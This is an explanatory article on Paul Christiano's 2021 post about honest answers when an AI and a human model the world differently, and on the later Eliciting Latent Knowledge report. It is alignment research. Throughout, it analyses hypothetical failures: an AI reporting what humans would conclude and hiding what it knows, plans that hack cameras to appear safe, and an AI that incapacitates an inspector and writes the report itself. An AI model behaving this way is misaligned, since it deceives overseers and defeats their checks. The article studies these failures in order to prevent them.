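# Paul Christiano on honest answers when an AI and a human model the world differently

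## What problem did Christiano's post describe?

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. On 13 June 2021 he published a blog post, "Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches", about a difficulty in getting an AI to tell people what it knows. An AI that predicts the world well has what alignment researchers call a world model, an internal account of which states of the world are possible, how likely they are and what a camera would show in each. If the model's basic categories differ from ours, the AI has to translate before it can answer a question about cats or trees. Christiano feared that training would favour a bad translation, in which the AI works out what a person would see and then what that person would conclude. This method gives the right answer as long as the camera can be trusted.

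### Training on the questions people can answer

Three days earlier, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano had described the training plan in which this difficulty arises. Developers train one AI to do a useful job, such as making money, and to answer questions on all kinds of subjects, such as why Alice just sent a payment or what Bob is thinking. To teach it to answer questions, people choose ones they can answer reliably, write down the answers and train the AI to reproduce them. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy.

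The developers want much more than those answers. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its owner would like to hear about the merger and the talks between executives that led the AI to expect it. Nobody can write training answers for questions like these, because only the AI knows the answers. So the plan depends on generalisation, meaning how the AI behaves on questions unlike the ones it trained on.

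Training data alone cannot determine which rule a model learns, because different rules can fit the same data. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. The rule that training finds depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Christiano mostly treats this bias as a preference for rules with short descriptions, measured in bits. Before any data is considered, each extra bit of description halves the probability that training would find the rule.

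Christiano distinguishes two policies. Under the intended policy, the AI honestly reports what it believes. Under the instrumental policy, it says whatever will score well in training, for instance by predicting what a human would answer. The two policies give the same answers to questions that humans answer correctly. Seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers gave Christiano the impression that many of the optimists among them expected to find some way to get the intended policy. Many alignment researchers thought the whole project hopeless, but Christiano wanted to find the simplest hard case before agreeing with them.

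Christiano already had two reasons for worry. First, people make mistakes, and if those mistakes get into the training data, a rule that copies people will fit the data better than an honest one. Second, an AI that has to predict people can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas answering honestly may require a new ability. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised these posts in his Alignment Newsletter and listed the world-model mismatch as a third reason for pessimism. His example was a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object.

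One reader objected that "honest" has no clear meaning here because humans ultimately judge every answer. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition. But suppose an intruder enters a data centre and edits the surveillance logs, and an AI that knows this replies that no one came in. That answer is wrong in a sense everyone recognises, and an AI could arrive at it by copying human answers.

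### The earlier repair

Christiano had already proposed a fix for the reuse problem in a post titled "Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers". In the post's example, an AI watches a few days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who have seen the next stretch of video supply the training answers. If the AI can foresee that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it should say so when asked. An AI that copies human answers predicts what those people would write, so it will conceal the blackmail whenever they would miss it.

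The copying rule seems simple to specify because a world model good enough to predict Alice can also predict the people who write the answers. The AI needs only a pointer to the right part of a model it already has. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano and restated it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), calls this the mimicry embedding. The AI passes the question to its simulated human as a string of characters and never has to understand it. The honest rule, by contrast, has to include a full translation between the AI's internal model and natural language.

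Christiano gave an example with invented numbers in which the world model takes about a trillion bits, the honest translation another 10,000, and the pointer another 1,000. Copying is then 9,000 bits shorter, so under a strict preference for short descriptions it is 2^9,000 times as probable as honest translation.

Christiano's fix was to describe the AI in two stages. The first stage contains both ways of answering and half the world model, leaving out the facts about humans. That takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage adds a model of humans, chosen only from those for which the two ways of answering agree on a set of trusted questions. Almost any human model picked at random would produce nonsense. If only one in 2^10,000 uses language correctly, ruling out the rest in advance saves 10,000 bits, so the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000, the same as for plain copying.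 Christiano describes this as letting the honest rule "pay for itself", because its translation already specifies how people talk and the human model doesn't have to specify it again.

This only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano adds a second, more careful process for labelling data, perhaps with help from AI assistants, that catches some of the simple process's errors. An AI that copies the simple process now gets those examples wrong. An AI could copy the careful process instead, but Christiano guesses that this takes 2,000 bits rather than 1,000, which gives honesty a 1,000-bit advantage. He calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic", and he still needs training answers with no errors that the AI could spot.

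Hubinger then found several ways to cheat the scheme. Keeping only the candidates that pass a check can reduce the information needed to specify any design, including a dishonest one. For example, a dishonest design can leave the entire world model to the second stage and require that the model be able to predict one part of each training input from another. That requirement pins down much of the world model. It may pin down natural language as well, which would leave the agreement check little to add, and the translation would no longer save as much information as it takes to specify. Hubinger also tried a version that checks all possible inputs, not just the training set. A human model that understands nothing passes that version, because the check ignores any question the human could not understand. So the repair had difficulties even with the problem Christiano had designed it for.

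### Two models of one world

In the June post, Christiano raises a different worry. He argues that giving the answer a human would give could still be simpler than answering honestly, even if the AI has no other reason to predict humans and so has no existing human predictor to reuse. To show this, he writes both world models in symbols.

The human's is W = (S, P, Ω, O).

- S is the set of trajectories. A trajectory is a whole history of events, such as a list of solid objects together with how they move over time.
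- P is a probability distribution over S. It covers how things tend to start out (cars are on roads, fish are in the sea) and how they tend to develop (mostly in line with Newton's laws).
- Ω is the set of possible observations, for example videos.
- O is a function from S to Ω. It gives the observation that each trajectory would produce.

A function called Answer takes a question from a set Q and a probability distribution over S, and returns an answer from a set A in ordinary language. It works only on the human's categories. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, it might return that there was one until recently but it has probably just left.

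An idealised human who sees an observation ω updates P on it by Bayes' rule and applies Answer to the result:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability of each trajectory s, given that it would have produced exactly what the human saw. Real people reason less well than this, but Christiano sets their errors aside because the problem would remain without them.

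The AI's world model has the same form as the human's, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The two models share Ω because both get the same video, but everything else may differ. Where the human's model has solid objects, the AI's may have small parts that drift between objects, which makes "how many things are in the bag?" an awkward question. The AI may also sort plants into groups, none of which matches "tree".

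Honest answers therefore need a correspondence c, a map from S′ to S that gathers parts into objects and sorts plants into the human groups. It loses information along the way. If the AI tracks bacteria and the human has no such concept, c drops them, and the human model registers only that Alice is sick. (Whether honest answers are good enough when the world contains things humans have no concepts for is a separate worry, which Christiano labels Problem 1.) With c in hand, the AI infers what is going on in its own terms, translates and then answers:

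IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

There is a second way to get from S′ to S, and it makes no use of c. Take a state of the AI's model, compute the video it would produce, and ask what the human would infer from that video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Christiano calls this the indirect mapping. An AI that translates with c* ends up giving HumanAnswer. Once the AI has seen ω, every s′ it still considers possible produces ω, so c* returns the same distribution for all of them, which is what the human would believe after seeing ω. The answer leaves out anything the AI had worked out beyond that.

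Such an AI uses its own world model because it often has to answer before all the evidence is available. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021), written by someone who spent a week on the problem with Christiano, describes people labelling videos with hindsight, so their answers are better than any human could give from the first part of the footage alone. To match those answers, the AI must simulate the room in detail. It can then point a simulated camera at the simulated room and interpret the resulting video as a human would.

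### A cat and a hacked camera

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A cat is in the room half the time, and when it is there the camera shows it. The human believes that when the room is empty, there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The video shows a cat. By Bayes' rule the human's probability that the cat is real is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999

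Now suppose that 99% of hacked videos contain a faint repeating pattern in the pixels, which appears by chance in one genuine video in a million. This video has the pattern. The human thinks it is noise, equally likely in genuine and hacked videos, and so remains 99.9% sure that the cat is real. The AI knows that the pattern is a sign of hacking. It compares 0.5 × 0.000001 for a real cat with 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.99 for a hack, and concludes with about 99.9% confidence that the room is empty.

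IntendedAnswer is then that there is almost certainly no cat and the video is false, while HumanAnswer is that there is almost certainly a cat. An AI using c* starts with "empty room, hacked camera" in its own model, maps that to a video of a cat, and then infers from the video that there is a cat.

These rules will be hard to tell apart in training. In 10,000 videos from this room, about 5,000 show a real cat, 4,995 show an empty room and 5 show a fake cat. Both rules give the same answers for the first two groups. If the trainers leave out the five fakes because they distrust them, both rules fit the remaining data equally well. If they keep the fakes, and the person writing the answers sees only the video, the honest rule is marked wrong on five questions and the copying rule on none.

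The low rate of five in 10,000 describes a world where nobody is trying to fool the camera, but Christiano is thinking of AIs that choose actions according to how well things appear to be going. A corrupted sensor can show a level of safety that no real precaution could achieve. An AI that searches for plans with the best apparent safety may therefore predictably end up with plans that hack the sensors. Christiano cares most about the case where people believe they are safe and thinking clearly about their future when they are neither.

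### What each rule costs to describe

Christiano calls this Problem 2. HumanAnswer requires the two world models. IntendedAnswer also requires c, which might be very complicated. If training favors short descriptions, it may favor HumanAnswer.

As stated, this argument is too quick, because the earlier repair was meant to offset the complexity of the translation. Christiano therefore applies the repair to the new case and compares a "good" description of the AI with a "bad" one. H stands for the facts about humans that are missing from the AI's world model.

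| Part of the description | Good (ends in IntendedAnswer) | Bad (ends in HumanAnswer) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's world model without humans, W′ − H | Required | Required |
| The function Answer | Required | Required |
| The correspondence c | Required | Not required |
| The human's world model W | Comes in with H | Required, at a discount because W and W′ must be consistent |
| The humans, H | Must agree with IntendedAnswer on the trusted data | Must agree with HumanAnswer on the trusted data |

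The discount in the fourth row exists because W and W′ describe the same world. They should, for instance, assign roughly the same probabilities to what the camera shows in the training situations, and anyone who already has W′ can use this agreement to shorten the description of W. Christiano says he doesn't know how to define "roughly", or whether such a strong condition is workable. To be cautious, he assumes the bad description can use it.

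Most of the rows cancel, and the last one shows why the repair no longer helps. It helped only because a translation into human language contains a lot of information about how humans talk, which makes H simpler to specify. But W and Answer together can be used to predict how humans will reply to questions, so the bad description also makes H simpler to specify. The remaining difference is between the complexity of c and the complexity of W, given that W is consistent with W′.

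To compare the description lengths of the correspondence c and the human world model W, Christiano starts from the fact that c and the AI's world model W′ together mostly determine W. Applying c to each of the AI's states converts the AI's probabilities over its own states into probabilities over human states, so choosing c indirectly chooses W. Suppose we draw a correspondence at random, with simpler ones more likely, and see which human world model it implies. Alternatively, we could draw a human world model directly, again with simpler ones more likely. The method that produces the real W more often gives the shorter description.

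Christiano expects the direct draw to win. People plausibly got their world model through something like a search for simple models that predict well in everyday situations. If so, a preference for simple world models is close to the best possible guide to the model people ended up with. There is no particular reason to expect random correspondences to produce anything similar.

The Game of Life write-up contains a blunter version of the argument. The AI must learn W′ to predict and W to understand the questions, so answering by way of observations takes only a few extra bits to connect the two. But understanding a question about cats takes only the human's categories and the function Answer. An honest AI could have both without learning how likely humans think a hacked camera is (P) or what they expect a camera to show (O). Christiano's version is better because it counts P and O toward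 the complexity of the copying rule.

Description length also decides the matter only between rules that score equally well. In a comment under the post, Christiano notes that HumanAnswer hedges more than IntendedAnswer does, since it spreads its probability over every trajectory that fits the video. His conclusion holds if the people who grade the answers have no way to prefer a confident one. If they simply penalised uncertainty, IntendedAnswer could easily do better. But then he would worry about a third rule, InstrumentalAnswer, which outputs whichever distribution p has the highest expected reward:

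InstrumentalAnswer = argmax over p of E[r(p, ω)], with ω drawn from W′

Here r(p, ω) is the reward that graders give to p after seeing ω. By construction, no rule can earn more reward than this one, and Christiano thinks it is about as simple as HumanAnswer.

He did not claim to have proved any of this, and he called the argument "kind of shaky". He said that the resources required are hard to compare without concrete examples of W, W′ and c, and thought that somebody should spend a good amount of time on such examples (the Game of Life write-up was a first attempt). c might turn out to require few resources. He also did not believe that human thought works the way the formalism describes, with one probability distribution over complete histories and an exact update on every video. He offered the setup as a case that existing techniques fail to handle, and he believed that more realistic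 descriptions of human thinking would run into the same difficulty.

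## What solutions did the post suggest, and where does each get stuck?

Christiano listed five possible ways around the problem. None looked easy to him, and he had not turned any into an algorithm he expected to work. He suspected that one set of ideas would eventually handle both this problem and the earlier one about reusing a model of humans, though those ideas might look quite different from his earlier repair.

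### The correspondence may be simple after all

The argument in the post depends on c taking more bits to describe than W, and Christiano saw two ways that might be false. Developers could specify c first and then look for a human world model that fits what c and W′ imply. c would then shorten the description of W, perhaps by at least as many bits as c itself takes to describe. Alternatively, they could specify both world models first and consider only the maps that make the two consistent. If few maps do, picking out the right one takes few bits. Christiano called the second idea somewhat implausible.

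*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a blog post by Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, gives a concrete example of W, W′ and c to check this against. Xu replaced physics with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

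The AI models the exact board and these rules. The human sees only how many cells are alive in each square of 10^7 by 10^7 cells. The visible region is 10^10 cells on a side, so each frame is a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and a new frame arrives every 10^8 steps. From these pictures the human has formed three categories: still life, which stays the same; soup, which churns unpredictably; and gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally. The human also has rough rules about them: soup can grow, shrink, settle into still life or emit gliders, and a glider that hits still life turns it into soup.

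Suppose the human builds a thick wall of still life, and an adversary converts part of it into soup arranged to keep the cell counts constant, so the picture doesn't change. HumanAnswer is that the wall is still life, and IntendedAnswer is that part of it is soup. In Xu's story, the wall protects the path of a glider, which stands for people working out what they want. The adversary can knock the glider off course while the wall looks intact.

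In this world, c seems to be short. A still life is a pattern that the rules leave unchanged, so the AI can recognise one by applying the rules once. A glider takes five cells to describe, and everything else is soup. A full translation would also need a cut-off for squares that contain a mixture. The human's rules need a fitted rate for each thing that soup of each density can do. If only HumanAnswer has to include those rates, honesty may well be the simpler rule here.

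The report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, December 2021) changed the example so that c could become computationally demanding. The human in this version knows a list of objects by size and behaviour. Type D has five cells and moves diagonally, while type E has 13 cells and moves along rows or columns at twice the speed. Regions that the human can't make sense of count as "active". An active region becomes stable on 10% of steps, decays into a four-cell object on 5%, and emits an E on 0.1%.

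To say honestly whether there is a D at some place and time, the AI needs a dictionary of the cell pattern for each type of object. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. HumanAnswer instead needs the list of behaviours. A dictionary entry records every cell, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the object. The rules of behaviour grow more slowly, because "moves diagonally at speed 1" is just as long for an object of five million cells as for one of five. If the rules for one object took 1,000 bits and each cell took one bit, the dictionary entry would be longer than the rules for any pattern of more than 1,000 cells. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about computing time, because the honest rule has to check every cell of a pattern.

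They conclude only that c could be more complicated than the human's rules, and even this assumes that large patterns have no short description. A million-cell object made of copies of a small one can be described by the small pattern and a rule for repeating it. An honest AI might also pick out objects by a few facts about them. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that thinks in quarks and looks for whichever arrangement of them is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle. That description is much shorter than everything people know about diamonds. But the search also has to exclude "whatever makes a human believe there is a diamond", and they did not know whether any simple restriction would do that.

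### Requiring the two models to change together

Christiano's second suggestion starts from two situations. In the human's model, REAL is the state where there is a cat in the room, and FAKE is the state where somebody has hacked the camera to show one. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the same situations in the AI's model. The correspondence c maps REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, whereas the indirect mapping c* maps both to REAL.

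c* seems odd when we compare how it translates nearby states. In some states close to FAKE′, the hack is slightly worse and leaves a visible glitch. c* maps those states to somewhere near FAKE, because a person would notice the glitch, but it maps FAKE′ itself to REAL. A tiny change in the AI's state therefore produces a large jump in the translation, whereas c maps nearby states to nearby states.

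Christiano wasn't sure that "continuity" was quite the right property, so he proposed something more general. Let T be a set of changes described in ordinary language, such as rotating the camera a little to the left. Let f′ make a change t to a state of the AI's model, and let f make the same change in the human's model. Training would then look for maps that satisfy approximately

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

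This means changing the situation and then translating it should give the same result as translating it and then making the change. Mathematicians say such operations commute.

For example, let t be "remove whatever is feeding the camera a false picture" and start from FAKE′. If the AI makes the change first, the camera shows an empty room, and c* translates this as an empty room. If c* translates first, the result is REAL, where there is nothing to remove, so the cat stays. The two results differ, so c* violates the constraint. With c, both orders lead to an empty room.

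But training also has to learn f′, and nobody can label changes to the AI's internal states. It could learn an f′ that translates the AI's state with c*, makes the change in the human's model, and then chooses any AI state whose video fits the result. Starting from FAKE′, this yields a state in which the camera shows a cat. Both sides of the equation then come out as "cat", so the constraint no longer detects any problem. Christiano considered defining a small change as one that alters only a few bits of the AI's state, but he thought such assumptions very brittle.

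The AI can already model one change, the passage of time, because its world model includes how things develop. Xu therefore considered requiring that advancing the AI's state and then translating it give the same result as translating first and then advancing the human's state. A map that sends everything to the empty grid satisfies this, since an empty grid stays empty. Training questions about soup would rule out that map, but Xu expected subtler versions. The human's rules predict gliders more precisely than soup, so if training penalises uncertainty, it will favour translations into whatever the human's model predicts best. In the extreme, the map could encode the whole world as a computer inside the human's model, where the human's rules would predict each next state exactly.

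The honest map can fail this requirement. The Game of Life contains glider guns, patterns that emit gliders forever. Xu's human has no concept of glider guns and calls them soup. An honest AI will say that a billion gliders are about to come out of the soup, which has a probability of roughly zero under the human's rules.

*Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* made an earlier proposal based on bisimulation, which means matching the states of two models so that each step in one mirrors a step in the other. Christiano and colleagues make a related objection to it. Suppose that in state X, someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state Y. A map that sends X to Y gets the best score, because the human's model starting from Y reproduces exactly what the sensors will show. The right translation, "a situation where the sensors look like Y", scores worse.

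### Better observations

HumanAnswer fits the training data only because it uses the same observations as the people who wrote the answers. If those people had many elaborate instruments as well as a video, HumanAnswer would have to include what each instrument would show and what a person would conclude from it. With enough instruments, it might become more complicated than IntendedAnswer. Christiano thought the most realistic way to achieve this was to have AI helpers, as complex as the AI in training, gather the information and design increasingly ingenious sensors.

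It isn't clear how people could delegate this. An AI that understands tiny machines could build sensors out of them, but people who don't understand the machines can't interpret the readings. They would have to ask the AI how the readings relate to what is really there and get an honest answer. Christiano considered it possible, but far from certain, that each generation of helpers could help train a better one.

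He also doubted that more sensors would keep making HumanAnswer more complicated. Suppose HumanAnswer starts out 5,000 bits shorter than IntendedAnswer, and each new kind of sensor adds 500 bits to it. After ten kinds, the two are the same length. But HumanAnswer could instead use a single rule, "work out the best sensors the helpers could build and what they would show". If that rule adds 2,000 bits, it covers every sensor and HumanAnswer stays 3,000 bits shorter. Christiano suspected that shortcuts like this exist, in which the AI uses itself as a model of the helpers and calculates how the contest between them and an attacker would end. If even a very smart helper can only build smaller and smaller cameras, the rule just needs an upper limit on what people and their helpers can observe.

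Christiano guessed that better observations would either solve the problem completely, because no attacker could fool the sensors, or give honesty a modest fixed advantage. The outcome depends on whether sensors are easier to build or to fool, and he wasn't sure how to state that assumption precisely. He also found it strange to need physical instruments to extract something the AI already knows.

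Christiano and colleagues still held this view in their December report, which uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Cameras that watch one another make tampering harder but may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and the researchers wanted methods that work in the worst case. They also thought it seemed dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

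### Representing the correspondence differently

So far c has been an opaque neural network. But its output is a state of the human's model, which people understand, so Christiano hoped that people could read at least part of c. For example, c might combine a network with notes that people can read, and training could find those notes by a method called imitative generalization. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, this method searches for the changes to people's beliefs that would best help them predict the data, and penalises changes that people find improbable. People could then reject a far-fetched dictionary entry even if it fitted the data.

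However, the input to c is a state of the AI's model, which people may not be able to read. Christiano and colleagues add that the beliefs that predict best may not include familiar categories such as diamonds. People who adopted those beliefs could predict the next video but might be unable to answer questions about anything except the video.

Christiano's other idea was to use the fact that W and W′ both describe one real world. If S* is the set of that world's possible states, a translation could go from the AI's state to what it implies about S*, and from there to the human's state, whereas the indirect mapping goes through a video. A real cat and a faked one are different states of the world even if they produce the same video, so this translation would distinguish them. The idea gets stuck because people have no description of S* that doesn't already use some world model. Christiano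 and colleagues use the same picture to explain what an honest translation is, but say they cannot specify the maps precisely or even show why such maps should exist.

The order in which training fixes each part might also matter. The definition of c* uses O, O′ and P. If training had to fix the translation before any of these, c* would have to include its own copy of all three, and c might be much simpler than c*. But Christiano's earlier repair relied on a similar ordering, and Hubinger found ways around it. Christiano saw no way to turn any of these ideas into an algorithm.

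### Describing the nuance

The last suggestion is to give up on c. Suppose Alice has a small number of unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill. The human's model has only "sick" and "not sick", and it isn't clear which of them c should choose. An AI that explained the complication, even without conveying its whole model, would give a better answer than either.

An AI that gives IntendedAnswer doesn't have to compute c as a separate step, because it only has to produce the final answers. Christiano therefore proposed asking the AI to explain how its categories relate to ours, rather than to answer in human categories. He didn't think safety required this, but it felt to him like the right behaviour, which made him hesitate about aiming for c in the first place. He gave no procedure for training an AI to do this. People would still have to grade the explanations, and an AI could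 learn to produce whatever they would find convincing.

Christiano and colleagues asked only for answers to questions that are unambiguous in human terms. In one of their examples, people believe that miasma causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. It should not say this if a poisoner made the guests ill. The AI never has to explain germs. Christiano and colleagues still thought the human idea of miasma was too vague for the example to be a fair test.

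### Changing how graders score the answers

Graders might also try to favour honesty in their scoring. Christiano considers this in his comment about hedging, and an example with made-up numbers shows the consequences.

Suppose a set of videos all look alike to a person. The cat is real in 70% of them and fake in 30%, and the person gives each video a 70% chance of showing a real cat. The AI can tell the two kinds apart. The grader scores an answer by multiplying the probability the answer gives each possibility by the grader's own probability for it, then adding the results.

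HumanAnswer gives 70/30 every time and scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. IntendedAnswer gives the true answer with certainty, which scores 0.7 when the cat is real and 0.3 when it is fake, so its average is also 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the grader deducts 0.1 from any uncertain answer, HumanAnswer drops to 0.48, below IntendedAnswer. But InstrumentalAnswer, which here means answering "real cat" every time, scores 0.70, higher than both, even though it is wrong about every fake.

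Christiano wrote that his conclusion holds under "some convexity assumption" on the reward. It requires a hedged answer to score at least as well as the average of the confident answers it mixes. This means the reward must be concave in the stated probabilities, or equivalently that the loss must be convex. The first scoring rule is linear, so it meets this condition with equality, and HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer tie. The penalty on uncertainty violates the condition. A quadratic score, which doubles the first score and subtracts the squares of the stated probabilities, satisfies it by scoring a hedged answer strictly higher than that average.

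| Rule | Plain score | With 0.1 off for uncertainty | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanAnswer (70/30) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| IntendedAnswer (certain and true) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Always "real cat" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Under the quadratic score, no answer scores higher than 70/30, so InstrumentalAnswer and HumanAnswer are the same. In all three columns, the score depends only on the answer and the grader's beliefs after watching the video, so the AI can't raise its score by using what it alone knows. Christiano thought graders might still be able to rule out HumanAnswer by checking how the AI's answers relate to one another, such as by requiring the AI to treat certain events as independent.

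## How did the post's ideas carry over into the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report?

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues restated the June problem as a story about guarding a diamond. They also calculated what happens when graders check whether an AI's answers treat certain events as independent.

### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it. Developers train an AI to run it instead. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to them. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that keeps the thief out might look the same in the predicted video as one that ends with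 a fake diamond or a doctored camera feed.

The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. So the developers add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. As in the naive training strategy, they train the reporter on easy cases and hope that its honesty generalises. The easy cases here are scenes where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

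Christiano and colleagues describe precisely how this could fail by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, with a probability for each variable given the variables that point to it. One variable in the human's net might be whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator goes through those points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the videos and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

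The report's direct translator does what IntendedAnswer does, and its human simulator does what HumanAnswer does, with Bayes nets in place of the post's more general world models. This match is inferred from the similar definitions, but other links are documented. Christiano added a note at the top of the June post saying that the report supersedes it. In an appendix to the report, Christiano and colleagues also explain why they stopped concentrating on an AI that reuses a model of humans it already has, which had been Christiano's main example in the "Teaching ML" post.

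Christiano and his colleagues made this change because of the June argument that simulating a person could be simpler than translating even without reuse. A method that prevents this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably deal with reuse as well. The new case also needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise whether or not the predictor models people. They called the change a small step forward. They doubted that honesty would be easier to train if the predictor modeled humans, for the same reason that the facts about humans cancel out in the June comparison.

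### What an honest translation leaves out

Even if the correspondence c is perfect, it drops whatever people have no concepts for, a limitation Christiano called Problem 1 in June. Suppose the AI's plan involves building tiny machines unlike anything people know. The machines could overpower people, and computers built from the machines are steering the future, but when the early part of the plan is translated into human terms, people seem to be in charge. An AI that gives IntendedAnswer might tell people that they are safe and free to think things through while the machines manipulate their thinking.

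Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem, but after more thought he considered it probably manageable. People need to stay safe and deliberate well, and to have an AI that keeps their options open and later does what they ask. They don't have to evaluate the AI's whole plan. If their deliberation goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then what to do about them.

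The machines could still corrupt the deliberation itself. But people's wishes about how they deliberate are expressed in human terms, so the machines can only frustrate those wishes by changing something that people have a concept for. In Christiano's example, the machines slightly bias brain events that everyone thought were random, so that people choose to make more paperclips. With the AI's help, people could find out that these events all lean towards paperclips, even if they didn't understand how the machines work.

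Christiano also answered the objection that the AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. He replied that an AI able to cause or prevent such harm must do some abstract reasoning about the long run. People would need an honest version of that reasoning, which need not mention tiny machines. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand in general terms why they have this effect or simulate them. Either way, the AI contains knowledge to translate. He concluded that events we can't understand matter only through consequences we can understand, as long as our AI is otherwise as capable as its rivals. This doesn't cover harm that no human or AI foresees, but an AI that shared all our concepts wouldn't warn us of that either.

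Christiano and colleagues made this restriction part of the problem by asking only questions that are unambiguous in human terms. They call this narrow elicitation. For example, if people look safe on camera, the AI should distinguish the ordinary explanation from others that would produce the same video, such as actors playing the people or tiny computers controlling their neurons.

For example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. If tiny machines in his brain affected the choice, the AI may still explain it as "randomness", because people had no better explanation of such choices. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". It would be plainly false to say that he answered correctly because he learned it at school. An object's history can also help when the object is a borderline case. If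 an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it is clear that nobody picked it from a plant.

Christiano and colleagues think people may be able to guide a powerful AI with such answers alone, by delegating decisions in a chain. A person uses the answers to compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, such as one who had dinner and one who missed it, and picks the one they would most trust to decide what comes next. The chosen version picks a successor the same way, and so on, until someone is wise enough to judge the far future. The AI acts on its best guess about what that last person would want.

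The chain can fail if something changes a person's values without visible signs. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation can't detect this, because it doesn't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nothing in between looks wrong.

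Their proposed defence is to compare many possible worlds. The viewer had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to watch, and in almost all the worlds where they watched a different one, they don't end up valuing paperclips. The unusual conclusion should therefore carry little weight. This resembles Christiano's June idea of looking for a bias towards paperclips. However, it requires the AI to say what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which a solution to ELK might not provide.

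Comparing worlds can also give the wrong answer. Suppose most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad without anyone noticing. Madness would then look like the normal outcome of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring the conditions to which people are adapted. They said they needed to do much more work to tell whether the whole approach was viable, but they found it plausible enough to continue with narrow elicitation.

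### Earlier work on changing ontologies

An ontology is the set of basic things and categories that a world model uses. The earliest write-up of the mismatch problem known to Christiano and his co-authors was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer has a clear way to tell whether it is achieving its goal.

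de Blanc proposed a map from the new ontology to the old one, which is also the direction of Christiano's c. The agent evaluates a new state by translating it and applying the old goal. In a small test, the agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor, and discovers that the corridor has five positions rather than four. The best map found in ten runs matched the ends correctly and split the middle position almost evenly between the two old interior positions. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end.

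Soares (2015), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the ontology identification problem in *The Value Learning Problem*. His example is an AI trained to value diamond, described as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The AI then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no carbon atoms as basic objects. It becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes, and its behaviour depends on the tiny probability it still assigns to basic carbon atoms existing somewhere. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced another of Soares's papers, about how an agent could use its senses to infer a universe that contains the agent itself.

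The diamond example also appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ontology identification problem*, where he is more concerned with edge cases. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are persons. We could know everything about their brains and still disagree, because the answer depends partly on what we value. He also suggests separating out a formal part of the problem, such as how to redefine carbon if it had only one isotope.

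Narrow elicitation makes a similar separation by setting aside what Christiano and colleagues call the other half of ontology identification, extending a translation that works in ordinary cases to unfamiliar ones. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but, after talking to researchers at MIRI and elsewhere, decided their focus was different enough for a new name.

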